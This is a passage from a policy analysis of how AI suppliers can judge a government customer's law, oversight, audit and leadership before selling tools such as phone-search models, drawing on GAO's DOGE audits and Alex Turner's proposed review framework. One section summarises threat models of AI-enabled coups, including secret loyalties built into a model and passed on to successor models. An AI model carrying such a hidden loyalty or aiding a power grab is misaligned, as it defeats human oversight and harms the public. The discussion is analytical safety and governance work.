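GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes hiring AI experts and monitoring the government's use of AI (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). That is welcome, but a supplier signing a contract this winter can't count on those experts because GAO hasn't hired them yet.

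### When an outside auditor asks for the records

GAO's audits of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, help distinguish an agency's ability to keep records from its leaders' willingness to show them. DOGE placed teams in many agencies, and members of Congress worried about what data those teams could access.

The National Labor Relations Board had the records to show whether the DOGE team had used its accounts. GAO examined the sign-in logs for those accounts and found no sign-ins from mid-April to late July 2025. For five of the systems, the team had never collected the laptops it needed. The logs cleared both the agency and the DOGE staff, which is a good argument for keeping logs when an agency sees audits only as a threat.

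The Treasury bureau that makes federal payments did worse, but it let the auditors see what had gone wrong. It had put in place five of 14 selected security controls for the DOGE team, and one member improperly sent payment information outside the bureau, according to MeriTalk's *DOGE access to Treasury payment systems created IT security risks*. It accepted three of GAO's six recommendations and took no position on the others. By September 2026 it had not carried out any of them.

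In *DOGE* (2026), GAO was largely unable to determine how much access DOGE teams had at six other agencies. Four agencies said the teams had access to more than 23 systems but did not give GAO enough information to show its extent. Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration did not respond to questions about access. Veterans Affairs had been one of the better agencies at filling in its AI inventory, so an agency that documents one subject well may not be open about another.

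Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, reports the agencies' reasons for withholding records from GAO. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration doubted that GAO could audit the agency at the request of a committee's senior minority member. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said the requests imposed "an undue burden". Three agencies cited lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO replied that none of this reduced its legal right to the records, and that it had routinely obtained such information before, including from some of these agencies. If so, the most likely explanation for the change is that the agencies' leaders had become less willing to share it.

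### Leadership as a record of conduct

A supplier can look at how the people in charge have used the powers they already have, but it can't know a minister's character and shouldn't try to guess it.

| Evidence | Reassuring | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Court orders | Leaders obey rulings they dislike while they appeal | They ignore rulings or obey them only on paper |
| Lawyers and watchdogs | Officials who object keep their jobs and their access | Leaders dismiss them or withhold records |
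| Past misuse | The agency reports it and changes its practice | Outsiders expose it and nothing changes |
| Stated intentions | Written orders limit how staff may use a power | Leaders promise to use it against opponents |
| Turnover | New leaders keep the earlier limits | Temporary appointees who depend on one person fill the senior posts |

Leaders' records of respecting legal limits are usually mixed. The Trump administration fired inspectors general without the required notice, but it later lifted its first measures against Anthropic after a court blocked them. In August 2021 President Biden backed a new eviction ban after saying that most constitutional scholars doubted it would survive in court. He argued that litigation would at least give officials time to pay out rent aid. The Supreme Court struck the ban down about three weeks later, and the administration stopped enforcing it.

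How an agency treats its internal lawyers is especially relevant under an "any lawful use" term, because they tell commanders what is lawful. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he wanted sound constitutional advice and didn't want lawyers to be roadblocks. A supplier should treat the department's legal opinions with more caution after such a change, at least until it knows how the replacements behave, even though a new defence secretary may reasonably choose his own advisers.

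The CIA's conduct in 2014, under President Obama, is a good example of how an agency can treat a watchdog. Senator Dianne Feinstein accused the agency of searching computers used by Senate staff who were investigating its interrogation programme. The director, John Brennan, firmly denied it. The CIA's own inspector general then found that five employees had improperly accessed the staff's files, and Brennan apologised. An internal board later recommended no discipline. A supplier could give the agency credit for having an inspector general who contradicted the director, while noting that apparently nobody lost their job over the incident.

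Britain's MI5 was years late in reporting its mishandling of intercepted data, though the home secretary told Parliament in 2019 that it was taking steps to correct this. In Poland, Jarosław Kaczyński, leader of the then-governing party, acknowledged in 2022 that the state had bought Pegasus spyware but denied using it against the opposition. Prosecutors have brought charges since the government changed. These are evidence of correction by the new leadership but do not prove the old leadership's guilt, and prosecutors who serve a rival government need scrutiny too.

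Stated intentions are stronger evidence when they are issued as orders. Hegseth's January 2026 memo, for example, soon shaped the contracts that three developers signed. Reassurances to a supplier are much weaker evidence. NSO, for instance, found its customers' promises unreliable.

### Could AI replace the staff a leader depends on?

Leadership would matter more if AI let leaders do without the people who now restrain them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), argue that it could. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that need spreads power around. AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could remove it in three ways:

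- AI workers or autonomous weapons could openly obey one person.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would pass it on to later models that it helps to design.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

Some researchers think that an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contrasts traditional coups, which need many conspirators, with AI-enabled ones, which might need only a small group.

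To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose reading 10,000 phones takes 100 officers, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing publicly or telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. If a model lets five officers do the same work, the chance falls to about 10%. The leader could reduce it further by picking the five most loyal officers.

Nobody has yet observed a coup of this kind. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research showing that elected leaders more often expand their powers gradually than seize them in a classic coup. That makes the scenario of robots surrounding a palace less plausible, but it weakens the overall argument less than it seems to, because Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe a slower route through surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents. A phone-search tool is useful for that route even without robots.

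*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that AI raises a state's capacity but makes its leader rely on AI agents and the companies that provide them. A leader who replaces officials with AI would then need the cooperation of any developer that can suspend the service. But a developer can't suspend a service running on an air-gapped network, so the leader's dependence gives it little leverage there.

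A model might also refuse. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggested training models to resist anyone who tries to subvert their purpose, and a reply called a version of this plausible. Armies understandably dislike the idea. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI that controls dangerous weapons can allow the disobedience that human soldiers sometimes show, and whether anyone should build such a system if it can't. Since the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic, a developer that trains its model to refuse risks losing the customer it hoped to restrain.

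Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but they reply that some are beyond any one person's power to remove, and that leaders may never consider seizing power if no easy opportunity arises. Another commenter worried that the warning could backfire, because leaders who fear a coup by their rivals may install their own allies at AI companies first.

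The nearest real evidence is mild. Offices in the US health department use AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on diversity programmes. The OMB official quoted earlier suggested using AI to check that policy documents are "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent". An elected president is entitled to have officials carry out lawful policy, but the same method would make it much easier for a leader to find officials who are quietly delaying an unlawful one.

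The argument that AI reduces the number of people a leader needs seems right, but nobody knows by how much. A supplier can still apply it to a particular product by asking how many people could stop its worst use now, and how many could after the sale. The number hardly changes for a payroll assistant, but for the phone-search tool it could fall from a hundred officers to five, so the people who command those five deserve much closer attention. The ministry could also fairly ask who could stop the developer's chief executive, since Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suspect AI companies as well as governments.

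### Political bias and written criteria

Findings about leadership can go out of date faster than any others. Changing a statute usually takes a legislature months, and building or dismantling an audit office takes an agency time, but a minister can leave overnight. A 2022 assessment of Poland's security services would have been badly out of date by 2024, after the government changed. The supplier should therefore date each finding and name the officials it concerns.

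This is also the finding that reviewers' politics are most likely to bias. A reviewer who dislikes Trump will remember the inspectors general and forget that his administration obeyed the San Francisco court, while one who dislikes Biden will remember the eviction ban and forget how it ended. Even honest reviewers can do this if they decide which facts matter after learning which administration each one concerns.

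Writing the criteria before assessing an agency makes it harder for a reviewer to treat whatever strengths the agency has as the ones that matter. In experiments published in 2005, the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess applicants for the job of police chief. Participants tended to rate whichever qualifications the male applicant had as the important ones. When they had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared. Hiring is very different from judging a government, but the reviewer's temptation is much the same.

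A usable criterion might be whether an official auditor or inspector general has found, in the past five years, that the agency withheld records from an oversight body or interfered with its work. This would have counted against the CIA in 2015, under a Democratic president, and counts in 2026 against the agencies that withheld records from GAO under a Republican one. The reviewer should also record the officials' reply and what would reverse the finding. A second reviewer could then judge a summary that omits the names of the country, party and leader, although many cases will be easy to recognise.

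Written criteria can introduce bias because they depend on published findings. The United States and Britain look bad on this criterion partly because their auditors and judges can investigate agencies and publish the results. An interior ministry may have no adverse findings if its country has no auditor free to publish any. The supplier should record that absence as a finding against the ministry. Otherwise, its most secretive customers will have the fewest findings against them.

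## From findings to a decision to supply

By the end of its inquiry, a supplier has both good and bad findings about the ministry, and its sales team is waiting for a decision on whether to supply it. Arms exporters, cloud providers and AI developers all face this decision, and each group handles a different part of it well.

### Three regimes compared

| | Arms vetting | Cloud terms | AI developers' policies |
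|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Officials, with ministers or the president above them | The provider's executives and lawyers | Executives or internal teams, often unnamed |
| What they examine | A country, a unit or a proposed export | How the customer used the service, usually after a complaint | Mainly the planned use; since July 2026 OpenAI also considers the government |
| Threshold for refusing or stopping | Written in law, such as credible information about a gross violation | A breach of the contract | Mostly the company's own judgment |
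| Sight of use after supply | Checks on where a weapon is, seldom on how anyone used it | Volumes, locations and services bought, but not content | Every request or none, depending on the route of supply |
| Power to withdraw | Can stop later deliveries | Can suspend quickly, unless the contract forbids it | Can suspend on its own cloud, but not on an air-gapped network |
| Publication | Totals, and the names of some barred units | Standard terms, and very occasionally a decision | Policies and a few contract extracts, but no list of refused customers |

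Arms officials have the clearest thresholds but learn very little about what happens after delivery. A developer that runs a model on its own cloud can monitor how the customer uses it, but its thresholds for supply are less clear. It could adopt a written threshold like those in the arms trade and keep its own monitoring, but none of the developers' policies discussed so far combines the two.

A supplier needs to be able both to see how a customer uses its product and to withdraw it, because either ability is of little use without the other. A supplier that has signed away the power to stop misuse can only complain when it sees it. Microsoft could have suspended Unit 8200's storage at any time, but for about three years it apparently didn't know it had a reason to.

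All three regimes have also made exceptions for customers they badly wanted to keep. The State Department gave Israel a slower vetting process, Google and Amazon reportedly accepted Israeli terms that overrode their own, and three AI developers allowed the Pentagon "any lawful use" of their models. Before such a customer arrives, a company should therefore decide who may grant an exception and who will be told about it.

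### The framework drafted for Google

Alex Turner tried to settle this while working at Google DeepMind, where he also publicly criticised Google's Pentagon deal. In March 2026 he spent his holiday drafting 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules, which he later published in a form that any cloud and AI provider could adopt. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he says a leading expert on the law of military AI called the draft "actually pretty good".

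The framework has two standards. Under the first, the company's AI may not help select and attack targets unless an identifiable person makes an independent judgment about each attack. A person who must approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them does not count. Systems that shoot down incoming missiles are exempt.

The second standard forbids an agency from turning bulk data, whether bought or collected, into profiles or risk scores of people it has no specific reason to investigate. If a person is American or on US soil, a judge must first have approved the analysis of that individual.

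Under the second standard, our interior ministry could search a burglary suspect's phone if it had legal authority to investigate that suspect. It could not load the data from every phone seized at a demonstration and ask the model who the organisers were, even if a minister had signed an order covering the whole crowd. Turner's wording is much stricter than OpenAI's published ban on "intentional" surveillance because it depends on what the model produces rather than what the analyst intended.

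Three deployment tiers then tie the permitted uses to what the company can see and stop.

| Tier | Where the model runs | What the company keeps | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's cloud | Monitoring, updates, safety stack and suspension | Any that meet both standards |
| 2 | The customer's premises, with a guaranteed connection to the company | The same | The same |
| 3 | An air-gapped network | The choice of model, and a licence that expires after 12 months | Work such as translation, logistics and maintenance |

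The third tier would have been the most burdensome for Google. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that Google Cloud announced in May 2025 that customers could use its Gemini models for secret and top-secret work. Under Turner's rules, Google would have had to move any targeting or profiling work from air-gapped systems to connected ones, or end it.

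In the third tier, the company would also supply only models built for one task and try to remove their other abilities. Turner accepts that a determined customer might restore them. His test is whether restoring them would be harder than getting a general-purpose model elsewhere. This test is easy to pass because anyone can download a fairly capable model, so it does more to ease the company's conscience than to protect the public. The 12-month licence also relies on the customer keeping its word unless the software stops working on the expiry date.

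Google's chief scientist would appoint seven senior staff to a review body that would apply the standards. At least four would come from AI research, two from the teams that serve government customers, and one from a field such as the law of war.

The ministry's phone-search contract could involve profiling, so the body would review it before anyone signed. The body would have ten business days from receiving the complete papers, and could take up to ten more. If it found a breach, it would tell the chief scientist within two business days. The contract would then be on hold until the chief scientist or the chief executive either fixed the problem or explained in writing why the company would go ahead anyway.

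The body could not block the contract. If at least six members still objected (five for a breach of the targeting standard), the dispute would go to a committee of the board, which would not have to act. Each year the company's AI staff would learn how many findings their leaders had overridden. An employee could ask about the deployment they worked on and could decline to continue if leaders had overridden a finding about it. The company could dissolve the body only after giving staff 30 days' notice and disclosing the body's unresolved findings.

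The framework gives the body one real veto, over removing the monitoring and suspension tools. Without those tools, nobody would know whether a customer was keeping to the standards.

Under Turner's proposal, if a customer insisted on an "any lawful use" term, the company would demand the legal memoranda that explain why the planned uses are lawful. The company's general counsel and the body's security-cleared members would read them, and a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance. This would greatly reduce the problem of secret legal interpretations, if an agency ever agreed to it.

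### What Google did with the draft

On 17 March Turner suggested to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the draft. Junior colleagues reviewed it first, but the senior staff never answered him, according to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. News of the Pentagon deal broke on 27 April, and Turner left the company on 9 June.

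This account gives only one side, and Turner warns that readers can't verify what he says about private conversations. There is no sign that Google has adopted any part of the framework. The company told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its usage policies and AI principles, and that employees have ways to raise concerns. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that this oversight was neither meaningful nor sufficient for military and classified work, as EconoTimes reports.

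Google's existing review can stop a project. According to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms in February after an internal ethics review, though the company officially blamed a lack of resources. The reviewers knew what that contest was for, but under an "any lawful use" deal they may never learn of a use they would have objected to.

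### Objections to the framework

Hassabis had told a biographer that he doubted a governance board would "do the right thing" under pressure. Turner replies that an executive who takes part in the decisions faces the same pressure, with company shares, friends at work and less transparency. Turner has a point, but the seven members in his design would have shares and friends at work too. His design is better mainly because it would leave a record when leaders ignored their reviewers.

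Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms. He thinks Google could then have walked away, and that an earlier show of independence might have led to a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. A coalition would have made a refusal much more effective, but it would also have strengthened the democratic objection to companies judging governments.

For governance due diligence, the framework's more basic weakness is that it mostly judges uses and barely looks at the agency. Reviewers would see the agency's legal analysis but would not have to ask who oversees the agency, how it behaved last year or who leads it. Ten business days is also far too short to study a security service, though it is enough to study a contract. The framework exempts ordinary cloud storage, so it would not have covered Unit 8200's archive of phone calls, although it would have covered the AI services that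 the Israeli defence ministry bought.

If the body neither objects nor asks for more time by the deadline, the contract goes ahead. Turner wanted to reassure the sales side that reviews wouldn't drag on, but an overworked body would end up approving contracts by missing deadlines. A contract for a phone-search tool should wait until the body responds.

Turner intended legislation to replace the standards, and the company could retire them once Congress had passed binding rules that were at least as strict. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to intervene earlier in the procurement process. Its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that AI systems be required to meet standards for privacy, robustness and oversight before an agency awards a contract. Such certification would spare each supplier from devising its own product tests, but it would provide very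 little information about the agency that receives the product.

### Combining the findings

Suppose reviewers score two invented police agencies under each of the four heads, from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong).

| | Law | Oversight | Audit | Leadership | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 | 1 |
| Agency B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.75 | 2 |

The two agencies have the same average score, but Agency A's score of 1 means that nobody outside it can examine what its officers do. Its good surveillance law doesn't make up for that, because officers can break a strict law as easily as a lax one if nobody checks.

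The lowest score can matter more than the average. Agency A's own system can catch and stop an abusive search only if the law forbids the search, the log records it, an outsider notices it, and the leaders obey the outsider. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these are 90%, 60%, 10% and 60%. Multiplying them gives about a 3% chance that the system catches and stops the search.

Perfecting the law would raise the result only to 3.6%, while increasing the chance that an outsider notices from 10% to 50% would raise it to 16%. An average would not show this difference, because it counts an extra point equally in every category.

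Now suppose the supplier runs the model on its own cloud and has a separate 40% chance of catching and stopping the search. The chance that someone does rises from 3% to about 42%. Monitoring helps this much because it doesn't depend on the agency's own weak chain. (The real chances are unlikely to be independent, since leaders who ignore auditors probably don't keep very good logs either.)

A strong score can therefore make up for a weak one only if it does the same job.

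| Weak finding | What can make up for it | What can't |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A contract term forbidding the use, if someone outside the agency can check compliance | A minister's assurance |
| Oversight | Regular review of the logs by an outsider whom the agency can't dismiss | A stricter statute |
| Audit | The supplier's own records, on a cloud it runs | An oversight body with nothing to read |
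| Leadership | Courts and auditors that these leaders have obeyed when it hurt | Internal policies that these leaders can rewrite |

The simplest workable rule is to set a minimum score in each category for each kind of use, and to consider the average only for agencies that meet every minimum. The minimums should be much higher for phone searches than for payroll. The supplier should apply them to the agency itself, rather than to its whole country as NSO Group does.

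Scores are also less precise than they appear. Two sensible reviewers might give the same ministry a 2 and a 3 for leadership, and a sales manager has an incentive to argue for the 3. If the reviewers can't cite a fact that supports a score, they should leave it out.

### Five possible responses

| Response | When it fits | Example for Agency A |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | The weak findings don't bear on anything the product could do | Transcribing its public meetings |
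| Supply for named uses only | The weak findings bear on some uses, and the supplier can keep those out | Payroll questions, on a system with no link to case files |
| Supply only where the supplier can monitor and suspend | A weak finding bears on the use, and the supplier's own controls can make up for it | Searches of single phones on the supplier's cloud, with a warrant number for each |
| Delay | The agency could fix the weakness within months | Searches across many phones, once a judge or auditor can read the logs |
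| Refuse | Serious abuse is plausible, and nobody outside could see or stop it | Any phone search on an air-gapped network |

Limiting supply to named uses works best when something other than the contract enforces the limit. For example, an agency can't use a payroll assistant for casework if the assistant has no access to the case files. But if the agency runs a general-purpose model on its own servers, it can use the model to search the contents of phones as soon as someone uploads them, whatever uses the contract names.

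The supplier may also be unable to monitor use effectively. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that companies are badly placed to police government use, partly because contracts often forbid them to retain any data. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but a single search for one activist's contacts may look like ordinary police work. The supplier would need a month of records to notice that every search that month concerned an activist. If a customer insists on the supplier retaining no data, the supplier should ask the agency to give an outsider access to its own logs, or treat the deployment as one it can't monitor.

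A supplier that delays its decision needs to state a condition and a date, so that the ministry has a task it can complete. For example, it could say, "We will decide in March, if the data-protection authority has confirmed by then that it can read the search logs." If the supplier says only "We have some concerns about oversight", the ministry has nothing to fix and the sales team has a reason to ask again every week.

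Some customers' demands rule out some of the five responses. An "any lawful use" term prevents the supplier from limiting supply to named uses, and an air-gapped network prevents monitoring. If a customer demands both, the supplier can only supply everything, wait or refuse. The supplier should point this out early in negotiations, because an agency that badly wants the model may give up one demand to keep the other.

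### Reopening the decision

A decision to supply rests on facts that can change. The contract should list the events that will make the supplier look again, so that the agency doesn't take a review as an insult when one comes. For our interior ministry, the list might be:

- a new surveillance law, emergency powers, or a new official reading of the old law;
- the dismissal of the head of an oversight body, or a body left with too few members to act;
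- a court order that the ministry ignores, or an auditor it turns away;
- a credible report of misuse, from any source;
- a new minister or police chief, or a disputed election;
- a plan to share the tool with another agency or move it to an air-gapped network;
- a new model that can do much more than the one the supplier assessed;
- a change in a cloud provider's terms that leaves the supplier unable to see the traffic.

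None of these proves that the ministry has done anything wrong, and most reviews should end with supply continuing. Turner's framework adds two sensible safeguards. The body would review every active contract once a year, and any two of its members could reopen one at any time. On an air-gapped network, a review comes too late to affect the version already in use, so the supplier has to be stricter at the start.

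### Withdrawing without causing more harm

Cutting off a whole agency without notice can hurt people who had nothing to do with the abuse. Detectives may be using the same tool to look for a kidnapped child, and a court may need records stored in it. But advance notice warns the officers who are misusing the tool and gives them time to finish what they were doing and remove evidence from the logs.

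The supplier can avoid most of this by withdrawing the tool in stages. If the ministry has been searching protesters' phones in bulk, the supplier could disable bulk searches the same day and preserve the logs. It could leave searches of single phones running for another 60 days under closer monitoring while the ministry finds a replacement. The contract should set out these stages and specify who keeps access to evidence.

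Turner's framework would require the company to have the technical ability to suspend a customer within 72 hours of a reasonable suspicion. If an immediate suspension would endanger personnel, the company could restrict particular functions while it investigated. If a customer obstructed monitoring, the company would have to suspend the service within 15 days unless the customer restored access.

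The agency should also get a chance to answer. Anthropic complained in court that the Pentagon had punished it without a hearing, and it should give its own customers one. The supplier can disable the suspicious function first, as long as the hearing follows quickly and somebody has the authority to switch the function back on.

### Who decides, and who is paid when the answer is yes

Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observes that contract negotiations, rather than legislatures, are settling the most important questions about how governments may use AI. Those negotiations often include people whose bonuses depend on closing the deal, and at NSO Group the business side also had a say in the final decision.

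Turner's draft handles the sales side's role fairly well. Sales would have two of the seven seats, so the body would hear how government contracts work, but members would step aside from their own teams' deals. At least four full-time staff would prepare the cases, and none of them could also work in sales. The ten-day deadline would run only from when the body confirmed that the file was complete, so a salesperson couldn't force a quick decision by submitting half the papers. No head of a business unit could override a finding.

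The draft doesn't cover sales pay. A company could pay its government sales team the same commission whether a review ends in full supply or in supply for named uses only, and pay no commission until the review closes. Otherwise, the people who know the customer best will have a reason to leave the worst facts out of the file.

As in ordinary Leahy vetting, a single well-reasoned objection should hold up supply, but only for a limited time, perhaps two weeks. After that, a named executive should decide in writing, so that one stubborn reviewer can't block supply to a government for a year. The executive will sometimes overrule the reviewers, and may sometimes be right to, since reviewers can be too cautious or may dislike the government for personal reasons.

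Reporting the overrides discourages them. Under Turner's plan, the company would tell staff how many there were but not which customers they concerned, and would tell the public nothing. Turner also hoped that having a lawyer present would keep the findings out of a victim's lawsuit while letting the company reveal them when they helped its defence. American courts tend to resist such selective disclosure. A company could safely publish more than he proposed, starting with how many government customers it assessed, limited, suspended and refused each year.

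### When classification blocks the inquiry

An intelligence service may be unable to tell a supplier what it wants the model for. Turner proposes that two or three reviewers with top-secret clearance read the classified part and give the rest of the review body an unclassified summary of whether the deployment meets the standards and why. If the rest were not satisfied, they could send in another cleared reviewer, from outside the company if necessary. The government could not hide the contract's existence, the agency's name or the general purpose from the review body.

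Turner argues that the government could not classify these summaries because they would be the company's own work. That seems optimistic, since a summary drawn from secret material can itself be secret, and an employee who misjudges what can be disclosed risks prosecution. Turner partly recognises this, as he would give the employee an outside lawyer and suspend the duty to report if that lawyer confirmed a serious risk. A government that wanted to keep a bad finding from the company's leaders might therefore only need to frighten one or two people.

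A supplier can avoid much of the difficulty by asking questions the agency can answer without revealing a target or method. Most questions about audit capacity are of this kind, such as how long the agency keeps its logs, who can read them, and when an inspector general last did so. The supplier can also ask whether a lawyer outside the unit has approved the planned use.

An agency that can't answer these questions probably has a problem that secrecy doesn't explain. The oversight body is an even better source of answers because it has less reason to flatter the agency.

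If the supplier still can't find out, it can usually accept the gap for payroll or translation. For surveillance or targeting, it should score the unknown as a 1, because it can't distinguish an agency that nobody can check from one that won't say whether anybody checks it. This is hard on a well-run service with good reasons for secrecy, but such a service can usually provide some evidence. For example, its inspector general could confirm in a short unclassified letter that the office can read the logs and has done so this year.
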